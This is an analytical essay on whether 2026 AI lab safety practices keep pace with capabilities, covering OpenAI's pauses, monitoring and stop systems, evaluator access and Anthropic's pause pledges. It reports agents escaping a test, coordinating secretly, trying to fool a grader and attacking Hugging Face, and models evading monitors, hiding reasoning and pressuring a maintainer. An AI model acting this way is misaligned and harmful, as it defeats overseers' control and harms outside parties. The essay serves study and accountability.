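In 2026 OpenAI twice stopped some of its most advanced training, let outside evaluators work inside the company and built a system that can halt its models within 35 seconds. But it failed to meet one of its new safety standards within five weeks of announcing it, and gave the evaluators less access than Altman had promised. Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause on its own. It then asked the world to prepare for a joint pause, and the Trump administration responded that the United States can't pause.

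### OpenAI's safety committee

OpenAI's board set up a Safety and Security Committee in 2024, the year the company closed the superalignment team. OpenAI listed Altman, its chief executive, among the early members, so he was helping to oversee his own decisions. That September the company turned the committee into an "independent Board oversight committee" that could delay a launch over safety concerns, as Peters reported in *OpenAI is launching an ‘independent’ safety board*, and Altman left it.

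Under the framework that OpenAI adopted in April 2025, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's top leadership accepts or rejects them, and the committee oversees those decisions. A safety researcher who loses an argument with management can therefore still hope the committee will intervene. But the committee has to hear about the argument first, and Toner complained that accurate information about safety processes hadn't reached the old board.

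In September 2026 Paul Christiano, whom Robinson later quoted in his essay, joined the safety committee. He had led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021. According to Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board* (2026), he has said that the industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to make the risk of losing control acceptably low. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, gave him a seat on its own board but made him only a non-voting observer on the company's. His lack of a vote there matters less because the safety committee belongs to the Foundation and, according to Jordan News, has the final word on releases.

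OpenAI probably wouldn't have picked Christiano if it wanted a quiet committee, but he is still only one of several members. The appointment also limits his work advising the US government's centre for testing AI models, where he will now stay out of all model evaluations and anything to do with OpenAI.

### Merging safety with research

While it strengthened the committee, OpenAI kept breaking up the teams below it. It disbanded AGI Readiness in October 2024, when Brundage left, and Mission Alignment in February 2026, after 16 months. According to *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* (Ropek, 2026), OpenAI had described the second team's job as keeping its systems "safe, trustworthy, and consistently aligned with human values". The company reassigned the team's members and made its leader, Joshua Achiam, "chief futurist", but he resigned in July.

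Days later Johannes Heidecke, who had run safety systems since 2024, left as well. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* reports that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told staff the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, who became vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain took over Heidecke's job on an interim basis.

The fate of OpenAI's Preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks, is in dispute. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded it at the end of July. A spokesperson told The Next Web, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and said that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain (*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026). The *Financial Times* has not withdrawn its story. The two sides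 agree on most of the facts and disagree mostly over whether to call several specialists with a common boss a team. Different people are now responsible for different risks, and Dylan Scandinaro, who had run the team for about five months, has moved to studying the implications of recursive self-improvement. Nobody appears to have lost a job.

Chen justified the merger by saying that safety work should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. A safety team that first sees a model at the end of development can only approve it, ask for a patch or hold up a launch that hundreds of people are waiting for. If its members help design the training, they may prevent problems. The Next Web adds that a central risk team can end up collecting warnings that nobody acts on.

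Critics argue that a safety lead who reports to a research chief has less power to delay that chief's model than one who reports elsewhere, and that a chief under pressure to release may not want to hear the objection. Splitting the work by subject may also leave no one below the executives who sees how the risks combine. For example, a model's ability to hack and its ability to deceive its monitors could each be tolerable alone but not in combination.

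Both arguments are sound, and a company could satisfy both by putting most safety staff beside the engineers and keeping a small separate group with the authority to block a launch. OpenAI would say that its Safety Advisory Group and board committee are that group. There is some support for this, since in early August the company slowed its next model only days after the reported break-up of the Preparedness team. But according to The Next Web, OpenAI didn't say who decided to slow the model, so outsiders can't tell whether the new structure worked or Altman was simply alarmed.

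Chen also told Wired that OpenAI was training models "at a much faster cadence", that release cycles had shortened greatly, and that the company had "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". Gizmodo quoted this and fairly noted that nobody had direct evidence of OpenAI cutting back its safety procedures to launch faster. But OpenAI had chosen the faster schedule itself, and Chen gave it as the reason safety work had become harder.

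### The pauses of August and September

OpenAI's first pause followed its agents' attack on Hugging Face and early signs that its Astra model might be dangerously good at hacking. The company said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold while staff did smaller ones to gather evidence of alignment. Much of the work involving Astra also stayed paused until the company could move it to more secure systems, starting with safety and alignment research.

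OpenAI did pause some training, but it did not stop building stronger models. It released Astra in early September, about two weeks after the August announcement. By 28 August, within ten days of the announcement, it had also begun training a still more powerful model. This may not have broken the promise about the largest run, because that promise covered only reinforcement learning and a new model starts with pretraining.

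OpenAI also introduced new monitoring rules along with the pause. It admitted that its earlier monitoring had not covered every training run in which models used tools. Under the new system, simple detectors check a model's internal activity at each step and pass anything suspicious to more powerful AI systems to investigate. The company aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. If the alert suggested that a model had crossed a critical security boundary, staff were supposed to pause the activity unless they could establish within another 30 minutes that the alert was false.

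OpenAI estimated that all this required extra compute equal to roughly 20% of the inference compute it was monitoring, meaning the compute used to run models rather than train them. If the monitored work used 1,000 chips, the monitors would need about 200 more. This figure is unrelated to the superalignment team's 20%, which was a share of the company's capacity. It is still useful because labs seldom disclose the resources that any part of their safety work requires.

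The new rules were tested on 20 September, when an agent in a training environment that was supposed to be offline found a way to contact an outside chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the alert came within 15 minutes and that a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours before somebody stopped it by hand. OpenAI beat its target for raising the alarm but seems to have missed its target for acting on it by about two hours.

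It responded more broadly than it had in August, suspending training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools, until 1 October. It abandoned the training run involved and planned to retrain that model from scratch.

Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, relays a Bloomberg report that Altman had already discussed a longer, voluntary pause at a staff meeting, to be coordinated with rival labs if they would agree. OpenAI was short of chips at the time and had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month service. The shortage may have made a slowdown easier to contemplate, since pausing training would leave more chips for customers, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI threw away a run it had already paid for.

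The pauses complicate the race claim a little. OpenAI twice slowed down alone, at what it called "a real competitive cost", and remained one of the leading labs. Its main rival, Anthropic, didn't immediately follow. Anthropic said in August that it did not need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, though Axios reported by the start of September that it had paused some training after incidents of its own. Two weeks is much shorter than six months, so OpenAI's experience shows at most that a lab can stop briefly despite competition.

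### The November rules

日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a detailed Japanese account of the rules OpenAI published on 18 November, describes a system called Control Room. When someone orders a research job to stop, the model's output ends within 35 seconds. The system works at the level of the machines that run the model, so it works even if a researcher forgot to build a stop function into a program. If Control Room breaks down, the models stop too.

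A fast stop button alone would not have prevented the trouble in September, when nobody stopped the run for two and a half hours. OpenAI therefore also wants jobs to halt automatically as soon as monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. It already had an automatic shutdown in September, so it is important to check that the new one works. To find out, the company has its strongest models continually attack the containment, which is a sensible test as long as those models use their full ability.

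At OpenAI, a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before public release. OpenAI says that giving staff access greatly changes the risk, because the model can then reach the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code. During research, the company relies mainly on containment and monitoring because alignment alone is not yet dependable enough to prevent harm. OpenAI's 2023 admission was about much smarter future systems, but by 2026 it was writing security rules on the assumption that it couldn't fully trust the models it already had.

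The November rules also introduced the safety cases OpenAI had proposed in September, and 日本時事新聞 reports that the company will stop training or withhold a release if the evidence falls short. This is much of what Robinson asked for. The weakness is that OpenAI sets the standard, writes the argument and judges it. The Safety Advisory Group may check decisions at each stage and the board's committee supervises, but no outsider has to agree.

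How binding the rules are also depends on where OpenAI puts them. In May it had published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices fit the new laws in California and the European Union. If managers ignored a halting rule in that document, employees in California would have a breach to report under SB 53, but they might not if the rule were only in a blog post.

### How much outside evaluators can see

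OpenAI had outsiders test its models before the crisis of 2026. In 2025, it gave testers early versions of GPT-5 to assess subjects such as deception, hacking and help with laboratory work. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June of that year, it received a version without the usual guardrails and could read the model's raw reasoning. But OpenAI kept a good deal of control. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what it published.

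METR got better terms that year for another project, its first Frontier Risk Report. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and review private evidence about whether AI agents could get out of control inside the companies. Each company could decide which of its private facts METR disclosed but had no say over the rest of the text. This is a reasonable compromise, though a company could still keep the most damaging private facts out of the report.

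Anthropic then pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same level of access as employees, and on 12 September Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Outside evaluators normally test what a company gives them, whereas employees can also follow a lead into another team's work and hear about problems informally.

OpenAI began narrowing the idea ten days later. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes four areas and seven principles for outside assessors. One principle was to give the company time to fix what assessors found before they published it. Security researchers usually accept such a delay, because publishing an open flaw helps attackers. But the delay suits a firewall flaw, which a patch can fix, better than a finding that managers ignored a warning.

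The protocols that OpenAI published on 16 November for its pilot with four outside organisations govern the scope of each project, conversations with employees, conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. Many safety researchers told NPR that the programme was far more restrictive than Altman had promised (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz, who writes the blog thezvi, praised the choice of evaluators and was glad that OpenAI had started voluntarily. But he wrote that the pilot plainly didn't provide employee-level access. He also noted that OpenAI presented it as fulfilling different commitments, those in the White House Accord, and didn't mention Altman's pledge. That looked to him like a retreat from the pledge, though he hoped the pilot would turn out to be a step towards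 it.

Mowshowitz is right that the promise remains unmet, but the access OpenAI has already given has some value. In October METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses. A company that only wanted good publicity would not invite outsiders to look for weaknesses and let them report what they found. But the same month, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in a dispute partly about contact with outside experts, so its staff had reason to wonder how freely they could talk to the outsiders.

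### Anthropic on pausing alone and pausing together

Anthropic's biggest change, however, weakened its safety commitments. In February 2026 it dropped the promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause if it couldn't put safeguards in place in time for the next level of capability.

The argument that careless rivals would set the pace if Anthropic paused may well be right, but it applied equally when Anthropic made the promise. A commitment to pause is also useful before it takes effect, because managers who know that a missing safeguard will stop the next model have a strong reason to fund that safeguard. Dropping the promise weakened that incentive. Anthropic did so openly and before the promise came due, so it is more accurate to say that it withdrew the promise than that it broke it.

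On 4 June, according to Axios, Anthropic became the first frontier lab to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause. Anthropic's Marina Favaro and Jack Clark argued that AI might soon be able to improve itself, possibly within two years, and that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" while alignment research and society caught up. SiliconANGLE misreported this as a call for the pause itself in its headline, *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026), and other outlets made a similar mistake about "Pacing the Frontier" the following month.

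Favaro and Clark compared the agreement they wanted to the treaties that limited nuclear weapons, but conceded that a training run is easier to hide than a missile silo. Any agreement would therefore need a way to detect cheating, which Anthropic said its research institute would help develop.

Critics suspected Anthropic's motives, partly because it had just raised $65 billion and filed to go public that week. David Sacks, an informal adviser to President Trump, had earlier accused it of using fear to win regulation that would hurt cheaper open models. Holger Mueller, an analyst at Constellation Research, asked whether it wanted a freeze to keep its lead. Another analyst, Rob Enderle, described the post as marketing and thought a global pause was practically impossible.

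Mueller's question is a good one, because a freeze helps whoever is ahead when it starts. But a freeze would also stop Anthropic from building the more capable systems that investors were paying for. The proposal fits the February revision, since both rest on the belief that a pause works only if everyone joins. Together, they make Anthropic's most important act of restraint depend on what others do.

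Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the July statement, and Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its wording. This is another reason to think the statement reflects what the companies wanted said as well as what their employees believed.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google and Meta both took part in METR's risk report and had senior people sign the July statement. xAI did neither. Labs that made few promises generally have few they could break, and OpenAI accounts for most of any list of missed commitments partly because it made so many commitments in public.

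### The promises so far

| Company | Promise | Made | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A board committee can delay launches on safety grounds | September 2024 | In force, though its part in the 2026 pauses is unclear |
| OpenAI | Staff pause a run within 30 minutes of a critical alert unless they can show it is false | August 2026 | Missed in September; tighter rules on halting followed in November |
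| OpenAI | The largest planned reinforcement-learning run waits for more evidence of alignment | August 2026 | Still waiting in late September; the wider pause ended on 1 October |
| OpenAI | Outside evaluators get employee-level access | September 2026 | Partly kept, through a more restricted pilot with four organisations |
| OpenAI | A formal policy for reporting serious incidents to the public | September 2026 | Kept by November |
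| OpenAI | Concrete proposals for pacing AI development | October 2026 | Partly kept in November, with no first limit, inspector or penalty |
| Anthropic | Pause if protections for the next level of capability aren't ready | Before 2026 | Withdrawn in February 2026 |
| Anthropic | Help to build the means of verifying a slowdown | June 2026 | The labs had agreed no shared limits by the end of November |

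OpenAI has been better at keeping promises it could carry out alone and describe precisely, such as a reporting policy or a stop button, than promises that required giving outsiders power over it.

In October, OpenAI said in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that it would soon propose concrete policies for making sure "that safety keeps pace with capabilities". On 30 November, Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, arguing for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that the limits would loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved. A lab would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before crossing each threshold, and the first threshold would depend on whether people could still monitor what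 models do.

Altman and Brockman want to measure progress by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the words that actually come next in a passage of *N* words the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, …, *p*ₙ, its perplexity is (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*N*). A model scores 10 if it always gives the right word a one-in-ten chance and 8 if it always gives it a one-in-eight chance, so lower scores are better. OpenAI calls perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ", and Pachocki had published the company's scores the week before.

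Perplexity takes little compute to calculate, and it tracks whether models are becoming smart enough to think without writing their reasoning down, which worries Pachocki. But labs could compare scores only if they all used the same text and none had trained on it. Perplexity also mostly reflects pretraining, so a lab could stay within the limit and still make its agents much better at hacking through reinforcement learning, the kind of training OpenAI paused in August. The limit would therefore need to be combined with other tests. Altman and Brockman have yet to say what the limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a lab that ignored it.

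### Lobbying and the government's refusal

OpenAI says it wants laws as well as voluntary limits. It has called for mandatory national safety requirements that depend on what a model can do, and has backed four California bills, including one on infrastructure for independent safety assessments and another on standards for AI auditors.

Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, thinks people should watch tech companies' lobbyists rather than their public statements. The companies have a long history, he wrote, of "messaging one thing and then paying their lobbyists" and trade associations to do the opposite. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that his example was OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat mandatory outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts.

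The two records are compatible, since a company can support standards for auditors and still oppose a law that would make it hire one. It might have sincere objections to a particular state's bill, or prefer one national rule to separate state rules. But OpenAI has asked for outside auditors in principle, and Pachocki hoped that mandatory standards would follow the voluntary ones. If OpenAI keeps opposing audit bills, it should say which one it would accept. Kokotajlo and Saunders made nearly the same complaint two years earlier about OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047.

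The federal government has so far preferred voluntary measures. President Trump signed an executive order that asks but does not require companies to submit advanced models for a 30-day review before release. On the day Coxon resigned, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected anything stronger. "We can't pause," he said. "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." He added that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead in AI.

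Bessent's argument applies the race claim to countries instead of companies, and it has the same gap. Anthropic and the July signatories had asked for an arrangement that would include China and let each side check the other. Saying that China wouldn't stop if America stopped alone doesn't address that proposal. The stronger objection would be that China would refuse such an arrangement or cheat. That is possible, but nobody can find out without negotiating.

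After the Hugging Face attack, two members of Congress, Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, proposed an AI Kill Switch Act. According to Lieu's office, it would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model that had taken a dangerous action its developer never intended. This would help with a model that had already escaped, but it wouldn't slow the training of new models.

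The companies can't easily fill the gap themselves. TechSpot reports that Altman's support for Amodei's call to slow development so that safeguards could catch up helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit. The labs could ask Congress for a safety exemption from competition law, and each can still slow down on its own, as OpenAI did twice. But OpenAI and Anthropic both say they need an agreement for a longer pause, and the government whose help they want has told them that the country can't risk one.

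## Does outside evidence bear the claims out?

Outside evidence most strongly supports the insiders' claims that monitoring is getting harder and that safeguards failed badly in the summer of 2026. It also supports, less firmly, the claim that OpenAI cut its testing time. It does not show how much computing power safety teams get, including how much of the promised 20% the superalignment team received. Much of this evidence is not fully independent, because the companies ran many of the tests themselves or decided what outsiders could see.

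### Less time for testing

According to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025), the *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut the time it allowed for safety tests from months to days. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* repeats the newspaper's report that testers had six months for GPT-4 in 2023 but sometimes a week or less for newer models. One current tester said, "This is when we should be more cautious, not less."

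The *Financial Times* cited eight people familiar with the matter and reported that testing had become less thorough and that OpenAI was devoting less time and fewer resources to reducing risks, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)* connected the story to Leike's complaint. The reporting is consistent with his complaint, but it covers OpenAI's conduct in the year after he left, so it can't confirm what he said about the years before.

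All these articles retell one newspaper investigation, whose sources were eight people involved in the testing. It is therefore further insider testimony, though the newspaper presumably checked it. Still, eight is a respectable number of sources, and other unnamed sources had already said that staff had nine days to test GPT-4o in 2024.

When a journalist asked about the story, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to the company's newly updated safety framework. That response didn't address the complaint about how much time testers had. OpenAI could have published the start and end dates of each model's testing.

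A better defence of the shorter testing periods is that calendar time is a crude measure of thoroughness. Automated tests can do in an afternoon what used to take weeks, and a modest update needs less testing than a new generation of model. Comparing the longest period with the shortest also makes the fall look as large as possible. But some of the work is hard to automate. A person looking for unexpected ways to misuse a model has to spend time with it first, and a tester who calls the schedule reckless presumably doesn't think automation has made up for the lost time.

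The record supports the claim that testing periods shrank, but it doesn't show that OpenAI skipped a test its framework required, or that a dangerous model reached the public because testers ran out of time.

### Harder monitoring

Pachocki's warning that OpenAI can rely less and less on reading its models' reasoning has much stronger support, some of it from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body that tests leading models before release. In May 2026, UK AISI published a forecast of how people might lose the ability to oversee AI systems, drawing on 25 expert interviews, and introduced it in *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* It then measured whether this was happening. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening,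 "some faster than we anticipated".

A forecast tested after it is published is stronger evidence than a pattern noticed in old data. The same institute published the forecast and tested it, so its staff may have been inclined to find what they expected, but some of the changes are too large for this bias to explain.

凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese summary of the findings, reports that GPT-6 Astra solved, without writing anything down, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best result from earlier models was about six minutes. A model that can do this can presumably also do a fair amount of planning without writing it down.

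Recent models were also better at leaving particular things out of their written reasoning when testers told them to, though they struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. UK AISI gave no figures for how often models do this without being told to.

In another experiment, testers asked models to break out of a simulated sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, under a monitor that could see their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of the attempts it actually made, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. A newer model, which UK AISI calls DERWENT without naming its developer, did so in 32%.

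The 45% figure excludes the 64% of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try. The model escaped unnoticed in 45% of the remaining runs, or about 16% of all runs. UK AISI was also testing a pre-release version with its protections switched off, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. The experiment measures what the model can do under conditions that favour it, not how often it would escape in practice.

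OpenAI's own numbers look worse. *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Says No Lab Has Solved Alignment* (Park, 2026) cites the system card for GPT-6 Astra as showing that recall, the share of misbehaviour a monitor catches, fell below 11% when the model was prompted to evade oversight. Park calls this a collapse but gives no earlier figure for comparison, and a model that can hide its reasoning when prompted may seldom do so otherwise. Still, a company has little reason to invent such an unflattering result about a product it is trying to sell.

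Insiders are right, then, that monitoring is getting harder, but it still works, and Pachocki didn't claim otherwise. UK AISI still considers monitoring useful, according to 凤凰网科技, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

### The Hugging Face attack

The clearest failure of safeguards happened at OpenAI in July 2026, when AI agents broke out of a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI published its account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on 26 August. Two METR staff members and Redwood Research's chief scientist published their own, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), the same day.

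OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a set of hacking exercises, some of them impossible, and meant to keep the agents apart. About 1,200 agents, many of them stuck on impossible exercises, found a way to leave messages for one another, and they exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 later joined the attack.

The two accounts differ slightly on the agents' motive. OpenAI says a primary motive was to find solutions online. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mostly wanted to learn how the automated grader worked so that they could fool it. The second motive is more worrying, because an agent that learns to fool a grader can cheat on every task it grades, not just the ones with solutions online. In this case, the agents had misunderstood the grader and gained nothing.

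Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board while the attack was gathering pace quickly joined in. A few refused, and some tried to stop the others. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents generally recognised the activity as unethical and outside their task, but thought it would help the group. This supports the technical claim that nobody knows how to make models reliably act on the values they have learned.

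OpenAI also found that attempts at complex cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the model mainly responsible, and that the training then reinforced them.

The dates in OpenAI's account show how long the warning signs lasted.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During a training run, an agent leaves the first message for other agents |
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices agents using the message board and reaching the internet against the rules |
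| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI's security team opens an incident and repairs the affected system, without grasping what the agents' messages meant |
| 8 July | Cybersecurity tests resume, and agents rebuild the message board |
| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's servers |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that it has had a security breach |
| 19 July | An alert prompts OpenAI to investigate, and it begins stopping the tests |
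| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its agents were involved |

Some people at OpenAI had seen the behaviour about seven weeks before the company understood it, and Hugging Face announced the breach before OpenAI knew its own agents were behind it. By then, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents had run their own code on 41 Hugging Face production servers. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and in the accompanying blog post that they "should have", which is closer to an admission of fault.

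OpenAI already had tools that might have prevented the attack. It used monitors that read models' reasoning on many of its training runs and most of its staff's coding agents, but it hadn't switched them on for these tests. The company estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. It also found that the protections it gives customers could make agents over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in this test. Both estimates may be too favorable, since OpenAI made them after the incident and had used what it learned to improve at least some of its monitoring.

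So the attack is evidence for two different complaints. The agents' behaviour supports the technical claim. The missing monitors suggest a more ordinary problem, that OpenAI had a reasonably good safeguard and hadn't applied it to the tests most likely to need it. Whether that was a failure of priorities depends on why the monitors were missing. OpenAI puts much of the blame on warnings that didn't reach the right leaders. But if *The New York Times* was right that executives put speed ahead of two employees' warnings about monitoring, at least some leaders knew about the gap and accepted it.

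The outside investigators can't settle this because it was beyond their remit. Wijk and colleagues concentrated on 7–13 July and didn't examine the earlier incidents in training, the later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, or how OpenAI investigated and fixed the problem. They worked at OpenAI for six days, took no payment and received over a thousand unredacted transcripts. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from what they published, but they wrote that it had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they said so. Their findings on what the agents did are therefore fairly independent, but almost everything about what OpenAI's staff knew, and when, comes from OpenAI.

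A commenter on the forum copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* complained that OpenAI had demanded very restrictive terms and then taken full credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted investigators to have editorial independence and the kind of access American crash investigators get. That seems like the right standard for the future. But Newton (2026) pointed out in *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* that no law required OpenAI to publish this much detail, and letting the outsiders in was also voluntary. A more secretive company would have left people with less evidence against it.

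### Other incidents, including a government's

OpenAI may not have been unusually careless. Axios reports that in the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta both said their models had also hacked real systems during pre-release testing.

UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes another incident, from one of the institute's cybersecurity tests that July. Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into real software and created fake accounts to press the software's maintainer to accept it. No real-world harm followed. The institute paused its riskiest tests, then tightened its controls on internet access and added real-time monitoring before resuming most of its testing, according to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

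This incident weakens the simplest version of the priority claim. UK AISI has no products or shareholders and exists to find such dangers, yet it also gave agents internet access that they used against real people. Commercial pressure may have made OpenAI's failure more likely or slower to come to light, but such failures can evidently happen without it. People who build and test these agents seem to have generally underestimated them, which suggests that safety can lag capabilities even when nobody has bad motives.

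### The late shutdown

Robinson's other example, a training run that continued for two and a half hours after an alert, came two months later. 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏* relays his version, which matches TechSpot's account almost exactly. Their agreement adds little evidence because both may draw on OpenAI, which had disclosed the problem to explain its second pause.

OpenAI's August account gives a standard for judging the September incident, the 30-minute rule for severe alerts, but it was published too early to confirm the incident itself. The company also described fully automatic shutdown as an eventual goal, so the automatic system that failed in September must have been either new or incomplete. Constantin reports no denial of the delay in OpenAI's reply to the essay, so Robinson's claim stands.

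Robinson's example reflects slightly better on OpenAI than he suggests. In the summer, the company took about seven weeks to understand what one of its teams had seen. In September, an alert arrived within 15 minutes. Monitoring had improved enormously, and the weak point was now the response to alerts. Robinson would still object to this pattern, though a defender of trial and error would call it progress.

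### Outside grades for the companies

The best-known independent grading of AI companies is the AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that has campaigned for a pause in developing the most powerful systems. *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026) reports that seven experts graded nine companies in six areas for the summer 2026 edition. Anthropic ranked first and led in five of the six areas. But the industry as a whole failed on "existential" threats, according to Digital Journal's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026).

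The ranking matches what former employees have said, with Anthropic ahead and every company lacking a plan for controlling much more capable systems. This is unsurprising, since the graders and the insiders read the same published frameworks and the same news. The marks are the informed opinions of seven people, and seven others chosen by an organisation less worried about extinction might have given higher marks.

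The index also measures several different things. The panel criticised Anthropic for "questionable military engagements", including a reported link between its technology and a strike that killed about 120 girls at a school in Iran. That is a very serious charge about how a customer used a system, but it is almost no evidence of whether Anthropic can control its next model. An overall grade that includes it is therefore a poor guide to whether safety lags capabilities.

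A low grade also doesn't show that a company broke a promise, because the panel grades companies against its own idea of good practice. Iowa Public Radio's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) offers the closest evidence on companies' own standards. Covering a third-party review, apparently the same one, it reports that leading companies had quietly backed away from some safety protocols. "Quietly" doesn't fit the most important case, since Anthropic published the policy in which it dropped its promise to pause. A company that lowers its standard can keep meeting the new one, so outsiders need to watch for lowered standards as well as missed ones. The missed 30-minute rule in September remains the best-documented example of a lab failing to meet a standard that was in force.

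The experts graded the companies in early July, before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, so their grades reflect neither the attack nor the reforms that followed. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), published on 1 December, introduced an index of how well models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones, including when users try common tricks to get round the refusals. This index can't fill the gap because it grades models rather than companies' safety work, and a company that rushed all its tests could still score well.

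### Evidence that safety is improving

Some measurements favour the companies. In its first report on trends in frontier AI, UK AISI found that the time its testers needed to find a general way round a model's safety rules had risen from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes this as a roughly 40-fold improvement. The testers still got past the safeguards of every system they tried, and several hours is not long for a determined criminal, but this is a large gain, and people outside the companies measured it. However, the gain is in stopping users from misusing a model, and most of the insiders' fears are about a model that misbehaves without any user's help.

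Anthropic has reported a large gain on that harder problem. In a deliberately weakened sandbox, Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios. Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 3.3% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). If that twelvefold fall carries over to real use, it is strong evidence that models need not become harder to control as they become more capable. Anthropic designed and ran the test itself, but this is less of a concern because it also published the embarrassing 39%.

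The bigger difficulty is that the models increasingly suspect they are being tested. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.2 voiced this suspicion more often than other recent Claude models, and Anthropic said this made the model's real-world behaviour harder to predict. In one government test, a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases, according to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

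A little arithmetic shows why this matters. Suppose a model suspects a test in a fraction *q* of scenarios. It misbehaves at rate *a* when it suspects one and at rate *b* when it doesn't. Testers then observe an overall rate of

*r* = *qa* + (1 − *q*)*b*.

People want to know *b*, because a model working in an office will often have no reason to suspect a test. This estimate uses 3.1% for *r* and the government's 96% for *q*, although the 96% comes from a different test. If the model behaved perfectly whenever it was suspicious, *a* would be zero and *b* would be 3.1% divided by 4%, or about 78%. If suspicion made no difference, *b* would be 3.1%. The true figure is probably much nearer 3.1%, because a model that considers the possibility of a test doesn't necessarily believe it is being tested or act on the possibility. But the headline result alone is compatible with any value from 3.1%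 to about 78%, and that range widens as models become more suspicious.

Suspicion of being tested can also make a model behave worse. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran simulated versions of the test in which the model had attacked real people. They found that it often told itself, for bad reasons, that its targets were simulated, and then attacked. A model like that may behave worse in tests than in real life, so tests could exaggerate the danger.

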